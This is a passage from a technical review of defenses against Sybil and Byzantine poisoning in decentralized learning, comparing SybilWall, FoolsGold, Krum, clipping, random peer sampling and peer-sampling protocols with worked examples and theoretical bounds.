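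Every node must also send the same model to all its neighbors in a given round. Werthenbach and Pouwelse cite existing algorithms that can enforce this.

Every honest node needs at least one honest neighbor, because otherwise it has no honest node to compare the Sybils with. An attacker with unlimited Sybils could surround a node completely (an eclipse attack), but Werthenbach and Pouwelse exclude this case. They suggest that an invite-only network with accountable members might guarantee an honest neighbor. This suggestion fits poorly with the purpose of SybilWall, since they argue elsewhere that invitations and other admission checks discourage people from taking part.

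### Where the attacker attaches the Sybils

Werthenbach and Pouwelse designed the Spread Sybil Poisoning attack to exploit each node's limited view. The attacker places its attack edges as far apart as possible, so that two Sybils rarely appear in the same comparison. It also tries to keep every honest node close to some attack edge, so that the poison reaches the whole network. The best placement is too hard to compute exactly for large networks, so the attacker approximates it with K-medoids clustering. It divides the network into groups and attaches a Sybil to the most central node of each.

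The attacker spreads its attack edges as evenly as possible across the honest nodes. With 99 honest nodes and φ = 1.3, it has 129 edges. Every honest node gets one, and the clustering method picks 30 nodes to receive a second. A Sybil can't connect to the same node twice, so a node with two attack edges is connected to two different Sybils.

The density determines which part of SybilWall has to stop the attack:

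| Case | Density | Sybils next to an honest node | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | φ up to a low threshold ε | None for most nodes | Dilution over distance |
| Distributed | φ between ε and 2 | Fewer than two for at least some nodes | Gossip |
| Dense | φ of 2 or more | At least two for every node | Comparison of direct neighbors |

Werthenbach and Pouwelse don't give ε a value. If a Sybil can have up to eight connections, an attacker in a network of 99 honest nodes needs at least 2 Sybils for φ = 0.1, 25 for φ = 2 and 50 for φ = 4.

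In the dense case, FoolsGold's calculation should work without gossip, because every honest node already has two matching Sybils among its neighbors. The sparse case is harder to defend. Dilution protects nodes several steps from a Sybil, but the Sybil's immediate neighbors receive its model undiluted in every round. It may also take a long time before a second Sybil's history reaches them.

### Tests with 99 honest nodes

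Werthenbach and Pouwelse built SybilWall into a working decentralized learning system and ran it on a computing cluster. They created each network by placing points at random on a plane and connecting those that were close together. They then removed connections at random until no node had more than eight, while keeping every node reachable from every other. No node joined or left during training.

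The experiments used four image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (grayscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The model was a one-layer classifier for the first two and LeNet-5, a small multi-layer neural network, for the other two. The default settings were φ = 1, λ = 0.8 and an uneven division of the data with α = 0.1. In each round, a node trained for ten passes over its own data. The label-flipping experiments ran for 300 rounds and the backdoor experiments for 1,450.

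They report nearly all results as curves, so the evidence consists of trends and rankings rather than exact scores.

Accuracy was lowest on CIFAR-10, the hardest of the four datasets. Werthenbach and Pouwelse judge SybilWall's final accuracy similar to what FedAvg achieves with a server. Label flipping was generally more effective on the two datasets trained with LeNet-5 than on those trained with the one-layer classifier. They attribute this to larger models leaving more room for the Sybils' histories to differ when a node compares histories from different rounds. If they are right, the thin margin between Sybils and honest nodes is a practical problem, and it could be worse for modern networks, which are far larger than LeNet-5.

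The backdoor's attack score started low but kept rising on all four datasets. Honest training does little to reverse a backdoor, because no honest node has images that pair the attacker's pattern with the correct label. With label flipping, any honest node that holds examples of the two swapped classes pushes the model back toward the correct labels.

On most datasets, the attack score took much longer to level off than accuracy did. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest that nodes could stop training once accuracy no longer improves, before the backdoor takes full effect. That would help in a project with a fixed end, but not in a network that keeps learning from new data. Nodes also can't measure the attack score, because they don't know the pattern, so they would have to guess how much damage the attack had already done.

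On CIFAR-10, Werthenbach and Pouwelse varied α from 0.05 to 1 and also tried IID data. As the data became more even, accuracy rose and label flipping became less successful, probably because more nodes held correct examples of the targeted classes. The backdoor attack's success showed no clear trend. The similarity test didn't mistake honest models for Sybils, even though more even data makes honest models more alike. However, the Sybils in these tests were as easy to match as possible because they all sent the same model.

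On MNIST, raising φ from 0.1 to 2, and with it the number of Sybils, made little difference to accuracy. The attack score generally fell as φ rose, for both label flipping and the backdoor, which is the opposite of what happens with a plain average. The drop fits the way gossip works, because a second Sybil nearby makes it more likely that a matching history arrives soon. The label-flipping score also fell during training, which Werthenbach and Pouwelse attribute to nodes collecting more histories from distant parts of the network.

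The result is less reassuring when the attacker can choose φ. A sensible attacker would use only a few Sybils, so the scores at low density matter most for security. Werthenbach and Pouwelse accept this. They hypothesize that SybilWall removes the advantage of having many identities, but state that it can't stop a single attacker. Combining SybilWall with a median or with Krum, a rule that favors models close to the others, lowered the attack score but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

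### How much gossip contributes

The clearest test of gossip would be to run SybilWall with and without it, changing nothing else. Werthenbach and Pouwelse didn't do this or vary λ. The closest they came was to compare SybilWall with five other aggregation rules on FashionMNIST: FedAvg, FoolsGold, Krum, Multi-Krum and the median.

When every honest node had four Sybil neighbors (φ = 4), most of the rules failed. Neither label flipping nor the backdoor attack seemed to affect FoolsGold or SybilWall. FoolsGold's success confirms that gossip isn't necessary when every node already has several Sybil neighbors. Most of the rules that failed had higher accuracy under the backdoor attack than under label flipping, even though the backdoor attack succeeded.

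At φ = 1, each honest node has exactly one Sybil neighbor, so gossip should make the greatest difference. SybilWall had the highest accuracy of the six rules under label flipping and was among the best under the backdoor. It stopped label flipping, as did some other rules, but the backdoor's attack score again rose gradually. Across both densities, SybilWall was the only rule that was always among the best, although it didn't rank first in every comparison.

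In a separate comparison with FoolsGold on the same dataset, SybilWall resisted the Sybils better and more consistently. This is the best evidence that gossip helps, but the two defenses also differ in how they treat a node's own model. SybilWall always gives it full weight, while FoolsGold compares it with the neighbors' models and may reduce its weight, even though it is the only model the node knows to be honest. Some of SybilWall's advantage may come from this difference, which doesn't depend on gossip.

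The fall in label flipping over time is a second, indirect sign, since a defense that depends on collecting histories should improve as it collects more. But honest training also counteracts label flipping in every round, and without a run that turns gossip off, there is no way to tell how much of the fall is due to gossip.

### A test by other researchers

Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie (2025), in *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning*, compared SybilWall with their own defense, SyDeLP, which requires participants to complete demanding computations before they can submit a model. The comparison also included MAB-RFL, a federated learning defense that adapts its choice of participants. The task was to detect spam text messages. Of the 100 nodes, 33 were malicious, and training lasted 100 rounds.

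The attackers flipped labels, reversed the sign of their updates or sent random vectors. In the uniform version of each attack, all Sybils sent the same parameters, and in the diverse version each Sybil produced its own. Mosqueda González and colleagues measured the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect model. It combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the model flags.

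They conclude that SybilWall "cannot effectively counter poisoning". Its failure against the diverse attacks is unsurprising, because those attacks break its main assumption. But it should have been well suited to the uniform attacks, and MAB-RFL performed about as well against those as with no attack.

Diverse label flipping defeated all three defenses, including SyDeLP, and brought the F1 score close to zero. Mosqueda González and colleagues suspect that similarity measures can't detect label flipping when there are only two classes or when the data is text. With two classes, swapping the labels reverses every answer the model gives, so the attack is no longer targeted in Werthenbach and Pouwelse's sense.

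The developers of a competing defense ran this experiment and, as in the original evaluation, presented the results as a plot. The conference paper doesn't give the network layout, the number of neighbors or the value of λ used for SybilWall, so it is unclear whether the similarity test failed on this task or gossip brought the nodes too few histories to compare.

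## The case for distrusting updates that are too far away

FoolsGold and SybilWall both depend on Sybils resembling each other more closely than honest nodes do. A slightly older line of research assumes the opposite. If all honest nodes draw their training examples from the same source, each honest update is a noisy estimate of the step that would most improve the shared model. These estimates cluster, and an attacker who wants to move the model elsewhere has to send an update outside the cluster. A defense that ignores distant updates forces the attacker to stay near the honest ones, where a minority can do only limited harm.

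The main attraction of distrusting distant updates is that researchers can prove a limit on the attacker's influence that holds whatever the attacker sends. FoolsGold's proof, by contrast, assumes that all Sybils share the same goal.

### Krum

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) first showed that no fixed weighting of updates withstands even one Byzantine node. An attacker who knows the other updates can calculate what to send to bring the weighted sum to any value. The aggregation rule therefore has to weight updates based on their contents.

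One candidate rule picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This works against a single attacker, but two can defeat it together. Suppose five honest nodes send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for some parameter. One attacker sends 100 and the other sends 17.5, which is the average of all seven values. The average of a group has the smallest sum of squared distances to its members, so the rule picks 17.5.

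Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, leaves the most distant updates out of each sum. If there are $n$ updates and at most $f$ of them come from attackers, the score of update $x_i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $x_i$. Krum keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. In the example, $n$ = 7 and $f$ = 2, so each score adds up the three smallest squared distances. The best honest updates score 0.06, while 17.5 scores about 807. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so it wastes less honest work.

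An attacker's update can still be chosen if it lies inside the honest cluster, but the proof shows that this does little harm if $2f + 2 < n$. Each update's score leaves out the $f + 1$ updates farthest from it, and at most $f$ of these can come from attackers. So for every honest update, at least one of those left out is also honest, and it lies at least as far away as every update that counts. The distances between honest updates therefore limit how high an honest update's score can be. An attacker's update needs a score just as low to be chosen, so it can't lie far from the honest ones.

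The proof also requires honest updates to be very close to the true gradient, the update a node would compute with unlimited data. With seven updates and two attackers, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be below about 14% of the gradient's length. With 100 updates and 33 attackers, the limit is about 1.4%. Making batches four times as large halves the distance, but larger batches don't help when nodes hold different kinds of data, a case the proof excludes.

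### The median and the trimmed mean

Other rules treat each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyzed two of them. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter. The trimmed mean removes a share β of the values at each end and averages the rest:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1 - 2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

Here $U_k$ is the set of values left for parameter $k$. For the seven values above, the median is 1.1. With β = 2/7, the trimmed mean drops 0.8, 0.9, 17.5 and 100, and also gives 1.1. The average of the honest values is 1.0.

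Yin and colleagues also worked out how well any defense could do. Suppose $n$ nodes have $m$ examples each and $f$ of the nodes are Byzantine. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

The first term is the harm the attackers do, and the second is the ordinary error from limited data. With 100 nodes, the two terms are equal when ten nodes are Byzantine. The trimmed mean reaches this limit for strongly convex problems, in which the error curves upward in every direction from a single lowest point. The median also reaches it if each node has enough data.

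Neural networks aren't strongly convex, and the analysis again assumes that all nodes draw data from the same source. Both rules also need an honest majority, and the median failed without one in the hospital experiments.

### A bound that depends on the honest spread

A later definition of robustness covers all these rules. A rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for every group $S$ of $n - f$ updates,

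$$\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the group. The rule doesn't know which nodes are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group of that size, including the honest one. For the honest group, the left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average. The right side is κ times the honest updates' own spread around that average.

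If all honest updates are identical, the spread is zero and the attackers have no influence. The definition permits a larger error as the honest updates differ more. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a slightly adapted version of Krum satisfies the definition for any $f$ below $n/2$, with κ = 6(1 + $f$/($n$ − 2$f$)).

### Krum on the five updates

The five updates from the FoolsGold example show how much the spread matters. If all of them have length 1, the squared distance between two updates is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. With $f$ = 1, Krum adds up the two smallest distances for each node:

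| Node | Nearest | Second nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | S1 (1.40) | S2 (1.40) | 2.80 |
| B | C (1.70) | A (1.80) | 3.50 |
| C | B (1.70) | A (1.90) | 3.60 |
| S1 | S2 (0.04) | A (1.40) | 1.44 |
| S2 | S1 (0.04) | A (1.40) | 1.44 |

The Sybils have the lowest scores, so Krum selects one of them and the attacker supplies the whole update. FoolsGold gave both Sybils a weight of zero.

With five updates, Krum can withstand only one attacker, so two Sybils exceed its limit. A higher limit wouldn't have helped. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts Krum to allow $f$ = 2 with five updates, but the adapted version still adds up two distances per node, so the scores stay the same and it still selects a Sybil's update.

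This outcome doesn't violate the robustness guarantee. For $f$ = 2, κ is 18 and the honest spread is 0.6, so the guarantee allows a squared error of up to 18 × 0.6 = 10.8. The Sybil's update has a squared distance of 1.13 from the honest average. Leaving the model unchanged would have been better, since an update of zero has a squared distance of 0.4.

Krum fails here because the honest nodes' updates differ so much. If A, B and C had a similarity of 0.95 with one another, each would score 0.20 and Krum would pick one of them despite the two Sybils. FoolsGold works best when honest updates differ and Krum when they are similar, so the choice between them depends on how uneven the data is. Werthenbach and Pouwelse used very uneven data by default, which may partly explain why most other rules failed in their comparison at φ = 4.

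### Uneven data without an attacker

Rules that discard outliers can do damage even when every node is honest. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) tested this without attackers in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, using two groups of nodes. Every node was connected to every other node in its group, but only one connection joined the two groups. One group held images of the digits 0 to 4, and the other held images of 5 to 9.

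Accuracy stopped at 50% with the trimmed mean, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) and MOZI, which keeps the neighbors' models that do well on a node's own data. The models in the first group never learned the other five digits, because the rules rejected the only update that carried information about those digits. Adding a second connection between the groups made no difference alone. Averaging the updates in small random batches before applying the rule helped the trimmed mean, but hardly helped the other two. All three exceeded 50% only with both the second connection and the averaging.

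Giving both groups the same mix of classes didn't fully solve the problem. In a version of the experiment that did this with CIFAR-10, each group's average model had an accuracy above 80% with the trimmed mean or the geometric median. The average model over both groups had an accuracy below 30%, because the groups had settled on different models.

### Clipping instead of discarding

ClippedGossip, the alternative that He and colleagues propose, uses part of every neighbor's model. Each node measures how far a neighbor's model is from its own and shortens the difference if it exceeds a threshold $\tau_i$:

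$$x_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\left(x_i + \text{clip}(x_j - x_i,\ \tau_i)\right), \qquad \text{clip}(z, \tau) = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert z \rVert}\right) z$$

Suppose a node has the value 1.0, an honest neighbor has 1.1 and a Sybil sends −5. With equal weights, plain averaging gives −0.97. If the node limits each neighbor's value to within 0.5 of its own, it treats the Sybil's value as 0.5, and the average is 0.87.

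In the test with two groups, ClippedGossip spread information as effectively as plain averaging. He et al. also tested it on two small networks with nine or ten honest nodes and two attackers. It consistently did best against the attacks they tried, including label flipping, and the geometric median came second.

Clipping limits how far each Sybil can pull a node in one round, but it doesn't limit the number of Sybils. If a node gives each neighbor a weight of one ninth, four Sybils can together move it by up to 4τ/9 in the same direction every round.

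He and colleagues prove that training ends up with an error of the order of

$$\frac{\delta_{\max}\,\zeta^2}{\gamma^2}$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest total weight that any honest node gives to Byzantine neighbors, $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest nodes' gradients differ, and γ measures how well connected the honest nodes are. The number of Byzantine nodes doesn't appear in the formula. A single attacker connected to everyone can do more harm than many Sybils with few attack edges. He and colleagues treat Sybils as a separate problem, but the result would also apply to Sybils if something limited their attack edges.

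The threshold is hard to choose because the formula in the proof uses the distances to honest neighbors, and a node doesn't know which neighbors are honest. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) calls this a major problem because the threshold is a very sensitive parameter. In their own experiments, He and colleagues based the threshold on the closest neighbors, a method their proof doesn't cover, and found that small changes to the threshold made little difference.

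### How many attackers a network can tolerate

Some networks are too poorly connected for any rule to protect. He et al. give an example with two large groups that again share a single connection. A single attacker connects to both groups, with one attack edge to each. Every node in the first group has the value 0 and sees what look like two other groups, one with the value 0 and one with the value 1. One of them is real, and the attacker is simulating the other. If the real group has the value 0, the honest average is 0, and if it has the value 1, the average is 0.5. The first group can't distinguish these two cases, so any algorithm gets at least one of them wrong.

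Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, turned this kind of argument into a general limit. It depends on the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network, which comes from a table of numbers called the Laplacian matrix:

$$L_{ij} = \begin{cases} \text{number of honest neighbors of } i & \text{if } i = j \\ -1 & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are neighbors} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

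An eigenvalue of $L$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Lv = \lambda v$. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and the second smallest, $\mu_2$, is called the algebraic connectivity. It is 0 if the network consists of separate parts, and it generally grows with the number of connections an attacker would have to cut to split the network. For two connected nodes, the eigenvalues are 0 and 2, so $\mu_2 = 2$.

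Let $b$ be the largest number of Byzantine neighbors that any honest node has. Gaucher and colleagues also allow connections with different weights. They call an algorithm robust on a network if it always brings the honest nodes closer to their original average in mean squared distance.

Their own rule clips differences as ClippedGossip does, but sets the threshold to the size of the 2$b$-th largest difference. With $b$ = 1, for example, a node shortens the largest difference to the length of the second largest. The node needs an estimate of $b$, but it doesn't have to know which neighbors are honest. One step of this rule multiplies the mean squared distance by at most

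$$1 - \eta\,(\mu_2 - 4b)$$

where η is a step size no larger than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The rule is therefore robust whenever $4b < \mu_2$. There is also a limit for all algorithms. If $\mu_2 \le 2b$, no algorithm can be robust on every network with those values. In a fully connected network, the rule tolerates just under one fifth Byzantine nodes, and the limit for any algorithm is one third.

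The following examples all have $b$ = 1:

| Honest nodes | $\mu_2$ | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Two connected nodes | 2 | Impossible |
| Ring of five | 1.38 | None based on $\mu_2$ and $b$ alone |
| Four, fully connected | 4 | Not ruled out, but unproven for this rule |
| Five, fully connected | 5 | Squared distance falls by at least 20% per step |

In the first case, the honest nodes P and Q have the values 0 and 1, and the attacker sends 0 to P and 1 to Q. P can't rule out that Q is the attacker. If it were, the two honest nodes would already agree on 0, and any change by P would break that agreement. P therefore has to stay at 0. By the same reasoning, Q has to stay at 1, so they never get closer to their average of 0.5.

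Gaucher and colleagues stress that the limit describes the worst case. A particular network may be defensible even if $\mu_2$ is below $2b$, but proving this would require using some other property of the network.

The limit is nevertheless severe for sparse networks. If 99 honest nodes form a circle and each connects to its three nearest neighbors on either side, $\mu_2$ is about 0.06. The guarantee then no longer holds if even one honest node has a Sybil neighbor. Werthenbach and Pouwelse's networks, which connect nearby points and allow at most eight neighbors, are closer to this circle than to a fully connected network. To shorten the paths between distant nodes and raise the connectivity, He and colleagues recommend adding random connections.

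Gaucher and colleagues tested their rule on much denser networks. In the main experiment, 26 honest nodes trained on MNIST, each with 20 honest neighbors and 1 to 11 Byzantine ones. Their rule held up well. ClippedGossip and two other defenses suffered more from a new attack, which pushes the two halves of a network apart at its weakest point, than from two earlier attacks.

These results are limited because each training experiment ran only once and the data was only moderately uneven (α = 1). The attacks aimed to disrupt training as a whole, so the results don't include an attack score. A bound on distance doesn't guarantee a low attack score, since a backdoor may need only a small change to the model.

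### Checking models against local data

A node in a decentralized network has its own model and its own data, which it can use to judge its neighbors. Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2024), in *Sentinel*, propose a defense that uses both, in three steps:

1. The node computes the cosine similarity between its own model and each neighbor's, layer by layer, and drops neighbors whose average is below a threshold.
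2. It measures the loss (a measure of prediction error) of each remaining model on a small set of its own examples, and gives less weight to models that do worse than its own.
3. It scales down neighbors' layers that are larger than its own, which weakens attacks that rely on oversized updates, and then averages the models.

Sentinel thus uses the same measure as FoolsGold but treats high similarity as a good sign. The weight in the second step is

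$$w_j = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(\ell_j - \ell_i,\ 0)}{\ell_i}\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the node's own average loss over the rounds so far and $\ell_j$ is the neighbor's. A neighbor with a loss of 1.0 gets a weight of 0.37 if the node's own loss is 0.5. Once the node's loss has fallen to 0.1, a neighbor with a loss of 0.6 gets less than 0.01, although the gap is the same. The test therefore becomes stricter as the node's model improves.

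Feng and colleagues tested Sentinel with ten fully connected nodes, of which one, five or eight were malicious. They used three image datasets, a set of short texts and a table of purchases, and compared Sentinel with FedAvg, Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, a defense that compares updates with a trusted model. On IID data, Sentinel outperformed the existing defenses against targeted and untargeted attacks. On non-IID data (α = 0.5), Sentinel and the other robust rules performed worse, which Feng and colleagues link to excessive filtering.

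The loss test has the same weakness as RONI, since an honest model can do badly on classes it hasn't learned. The test can also miss targeted attacks, because a node's own examples don't contain a backdoor's pattern, and a node with no 1s in its data can't detect that a neighbor's model classifies them as 7s.

In *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2025), each node trusts its neighbors less the further their models are from a local consensus, such as the coordinate-wise median. Bouhaddi and Adi point out that this fails when colluding neighbors send similar models, because the attackers then appear trustworthy. Their defense therefore raises an alarm when the neighbors' models differ very little, most neighbors have a high trust score, and the node's own loss remains high. The node then relies mainly on its own model for a while. Requiring high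 loss prevents false alarms when honest nodes agree, but a targeted attack that leaves the node's loss low won't trigger the alarm.

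## The case for choosing at random whom to listen to

Krum, the trimmed mean and clipping all need a limit on the share of received models that come from attackers. In a fixed network, an attacker can break that limit by attaching several Sybils to the same node. Another line of research therefore controls which peers a node listens to before it aggregates their models. If every node picks new peers at random in each round, the attacker can't choose its victims, and a node is unlikely to meet more than a limited number of attackers.

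### Sending models to random peers

Random exchange began as a way to train faster. *Epidemic Learning* (de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) proposes an algorithm in which each node sends its model to a new random set of $s$ other nodes every round. Models spread faster this way because they don't have to pass through the same few neighbors. With 96 nodes training on CIFAR-10, accuracy after 3,000 rounds was 65.3%, compared with 63.4% in a fixed network and 61.8% in an unlucky fixed network where only two connections linked one part to the other.

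De Vos and colleagues did not consider attackers, and their algorithm is easy for a dishonest node to exploit. An honest node sends its model to $s$ nodes per round, but nothing stops an attacker from sending one to every node. Suppose 20 of 100 nodes are attackers and $s$ = 15. Each honest node then receives about 12 models from the other 79 honest nodes and 20 from the attackers, so most of the models it receives each round come from attackers.

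De Vos and colleagues suggest that a busy node could ignore further models once it has received a set number. This evens out the workload, but attackers could fill the quota by sending their models first.

### Asking random peers for models

El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, reverse the direction. In their algorithm, Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL), a node receives only the models it asks for. Each round has three steps:

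1. The node trains its model on its own data. It uses momentum, a running average of its gradients, to reduce noise.
2. It picks $s$ other nodes at random and requests their models.
3. It combines these $s$ models with its own, using a robust aggregation rule.

An attacker can answer a request with any model and can send different models to different nodes, but it can't make a node request a model from it. In the example with 20 attackers, a node that requests 15 models gets about three from attackers on average, no matter how many the attackers want to send.

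Attackers can still answer late to slow everyone down. El Mrini and colleagues exclude this by assuming that all nodes work in step and that honest nodes always answer promptly. They leave the problem open for networks in which honest nodes can be slow too. RPEL also assumes that every node can reach every other node equally easily, which Werthenbach and Pouwelse did not assume.

### How many attackers a sample contains

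Suppose $f$ of the $n$ nodes are attackers and an honest node asks $s$ of the other $n - 1$. The number of attackers in its sample, $X$, follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement:

$$P(X = k) = \frac{\binom{f}{k}\binom{n-1-f}{s-k}}{\binom{n-1}{s}}$$

The numerator counts the samples with exactly $k$ attackers, and the denominator counts all possible samples.

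The worst sample matters more than the average one. If 10 of 100 nodes are attackers, a sample of $s$ = 15 nodes contains 1.5 attackers on average. But the 90 honest nodes draw 18,000 samples in 200 rounds, and at least one of those is quite likely to contain seven attackers. The chance that at least one contains eight or more is only about 3%.

El Mrini and colleagues therefore set a number $\hat{b}$ that, with high probability, no honest node's sample exceeds in any round. The effective adversarial fraction is

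$$\frac{\hat{b}}{s + 1}$$

The denominator includes the node's own model. In this example, $\hat{b}$ = 7 and the fraction is 7/16, or about 0.44, although attackers make up only 10% of the network. The aggregation rule has to tolerate the larger fraction, and no rule of this kind works once the fraction reaches one half.

Larger samples bring the effective fraction closer to the attackers' real share. El Mrini and colleagues prove that a suitable $\hat{b}$ exists if

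$$s \ge \left\lceil \max\left\{\frac{1}{(1/2 - f/n)^2},\ \frac{3}{f/n}\right\} \ln\frac{4TH}{1-p} \right\rceil + 2$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $H$ is the number of honest nodes and $p$ is the required probability that the limit holds throughout training. For a fixed share of attackers, the size of the network enters only through the logarithm. With 20% attackers, 200 rounds and $p$ = 0.99, a network of 1,000 nodes needs 272 requests per node, and one of 100,000 nodes needs 341. The reason is that the chance of a bad sample falls exponentially as $s$ grows, while the number of draws grows only in proportion to the network.

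The lemma gives a number of requests far higher than necessary, so in practice El Mrini and colleagues choose $s$ by simulation. They draw a random number of attackers for every honest node in every round, record the highest, and repeat this several times for different values of $s$. They use the smallest $s$ that keeps the effective fraction below the desired level.

### An example with 20% attackers

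In a very large network, removing one node hardly changes the odds for the next draw, so the simpler binomial distribution is accurate enough. If 20% of the nodes are attackers, each request reaches one with probability 0.2. A sample counts as a breach if attackers supply at least half of the models the node combines, counting its own model in the total.

| Requests per round | Attackers needed for a breach | Chance per sample | Expected breaches in 16,000 samples |
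|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 0.42% | 68 |
| 30 | 16 | 0.005% | About 1 |
| 50 | 26 | 0.00005% | 0.008 |

A network with 800 honest nodes draws 16,000 samples in 20 rounds. Raising the number of requests from 15 to 30 doubles the traffic and makes breaches about 80 times rarer.

A breach gives the attackers control over one node's model for one round. The node may recover when it next combines its model with honest ones, but other nodes may already have requested the bad model. The convergence proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes no breach occurs.

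Random choice doesn't keep attackers out either. With 15 requests, about 96% of samples contain at least one attacker, so nodes still need a robust aggregation rule.

El Mrini and colleagues simulated a network of 100,000 nodes with 10% attackers and found that 30 requests per node kept an honest majority in every sample for 200 rounds. But they also put the number of honest nodes at 80,000, which would mean 20% attackers. At that share, 30 requests would not be enough, because the binomial formula predicts more than 800 samples without an honest majority.

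### Tests on images

In the training experiments, the attackers knew everything, including which models each node had received from honest peers, and used this to design their answers. They tried three untargeted attacks. The honest nodes first applied NNM, which replaces each model with the average of the models closest to it, and then took the trimmed mean.

| Dataset | Nodes | Attackers | Requests | Effective fraction | Accuracy |
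|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10 (10%) | 15 | 0.44 | Very high (shown only as a curve) |
| MNIST | 30 | 6 (20%) | 15 | 0.375 | Very high (shown only as a curve) |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3 (15%) | 6 | 0.43 | Close to 75% |

The smaller MNIST network tolerates a larger share of attackers because six attackers cannot be a majority among 16 models. With 15 requests, the network of 100 could withstand at most ten attackers.

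On CIFAR-10, six requests per node gave about the same accuracy as asking all 19 other nodes, with less than a third of the traffic. El Mrini and colleagues also compared RPEL with ClippedGossip and two other defenses on fixed random networks with the same number of connections. RPEL was more robust, especially when each node had few connections, and the difference was clearest for the honest node with the worst final model.

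These results provide little evidence about Sybils with a targeted goal. All the attacks were meant to disrupt training as a whole, so there is no attack score. The main CIFAR-10 test used nearly even data (α = 10), although El Mrini and colleagues report that RPEL also remained robust in further tests with less even data (α = 1 and α = 0.5). They ran each main experiment only two or three times.

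### Who supplies the random peers

RPEL's guarantee assumes that nodes draw peers from the full list of participants. In a large network, a node usually has only a short list of addresses, called a view, which a peer-sampling protocol regularly refreshes. According to *PeerSwap* (2024), even a small bias in this sampling can harm the convergence of decentralized learning.

Attackers can heavily bias which peers honest nodes contact. In a typical protocol, a node announces its own address to some peers (a push) and asks others for their lists of known peers (a pull). Attackers announce themselves as often as they can and answer every pull with a list of other attackers. Honest nodes then contact attackers more often and pass the attackers' addresses on to others.

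In a simple model, each node rebuilds its whole view from the answers to its pulls. If honest nodes make up a share $h$ of its view, they send a share $h$ of the answers, and a share $h$ of the addresses in their answers belong to honest nodes. The honest share of the new view is therefore $h^2$. Starting from 80%, it falls to 64%, 41%, 17% and 3% in four rounds.

BRAHMS, a protocol from 2008, is the starting point for many defenses against this. *RAPTEE* (2022) extends it with nodes that run on trusted hardware. BRAHMS uses four measures:

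- It limits how many pushes a node can send, for example by requiring a computational puzzle for each.
- A node doesn't update its view in a round in which it receives more pushes than expected, since this suggests that someone is targeting it.
- Pushes and pulls each fill a fixed part of the view, so neither can crowd out the other.
- The rest of the view comes from a history sample, which repetition can't influence.

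Each entry in the history sample has its own hash function, which turns an address into a number that looks random but is always the same for that address. The entry keeps the address with the lowest number seen so far. If an honest address gets 0.12 and an attacker's gets 0.35, the entry keeps the honest address even if the attacker's arrives a thousand times.

The parts of the view that come from pushes and pulls don't have this protection. In *AUPE*, Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère (2026) simulated 10,000 nodes, 26% of them attackers. Under BRAHMS, attackers ended up with 77% of the entries in honest nodes' views.

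BASALT, by Auvolat, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), chooses every entry in the view by the lowest-hash method and regularly replaces some of the hash functions, so that nodes keep meeting new peers. Nodes also prefer to contact the peers whose addresses they have received least often, which puts attackers who advertise heavily at a disadvantage. Auvolat and colleagues report that attackers' share of the samples stays very close to their share of the network. In the simulations of Mukam and colleagues, however, attackers made up more than 90% of BASALT's views once they exceeded 24% of the network. The settings may explain part of the disagreement, since Auvolat and colleagues found, for example, that BASALT resists attackers better when a node replaces many hash functions at once.

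AUPE adds a counter to BRAHMS. Each node records how often it has received every address and accepts an address with a probability of

$$\frac{\text{lowest count of any address}}{\text{count of this address}}$$

If the rarest address has arrived five times and an attacker's has arrived 50 times, the node accepts the attacker's with 10% probability. This reduced the attackers' share of views from 77% to 46% in the simulation with 26% attackers. Mukam and colleagues claim near-perfect resilience at 26%, but that evidently requires trusted nodes, which run on secure hardware and combine their counts.

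A patient attacker can defeat these counters. *Hopper*, a second paper by Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère (2026), describes an attack in which the attackers behave normally for a long time before they start flooding. Suppose every address has a count of 10,000 when the flood begins. For the next 100 rounds, each honest address arrives once per round and each attacker's address ten times. The counts are then 10,100 and 11,000, so the node accepts the attackers' addresses almost as readily as the honest ones. In a simulation of 1,000 nodes with 20% attackers, the attack raised the attackers' share of AUPE's views from 20% to about 68%.

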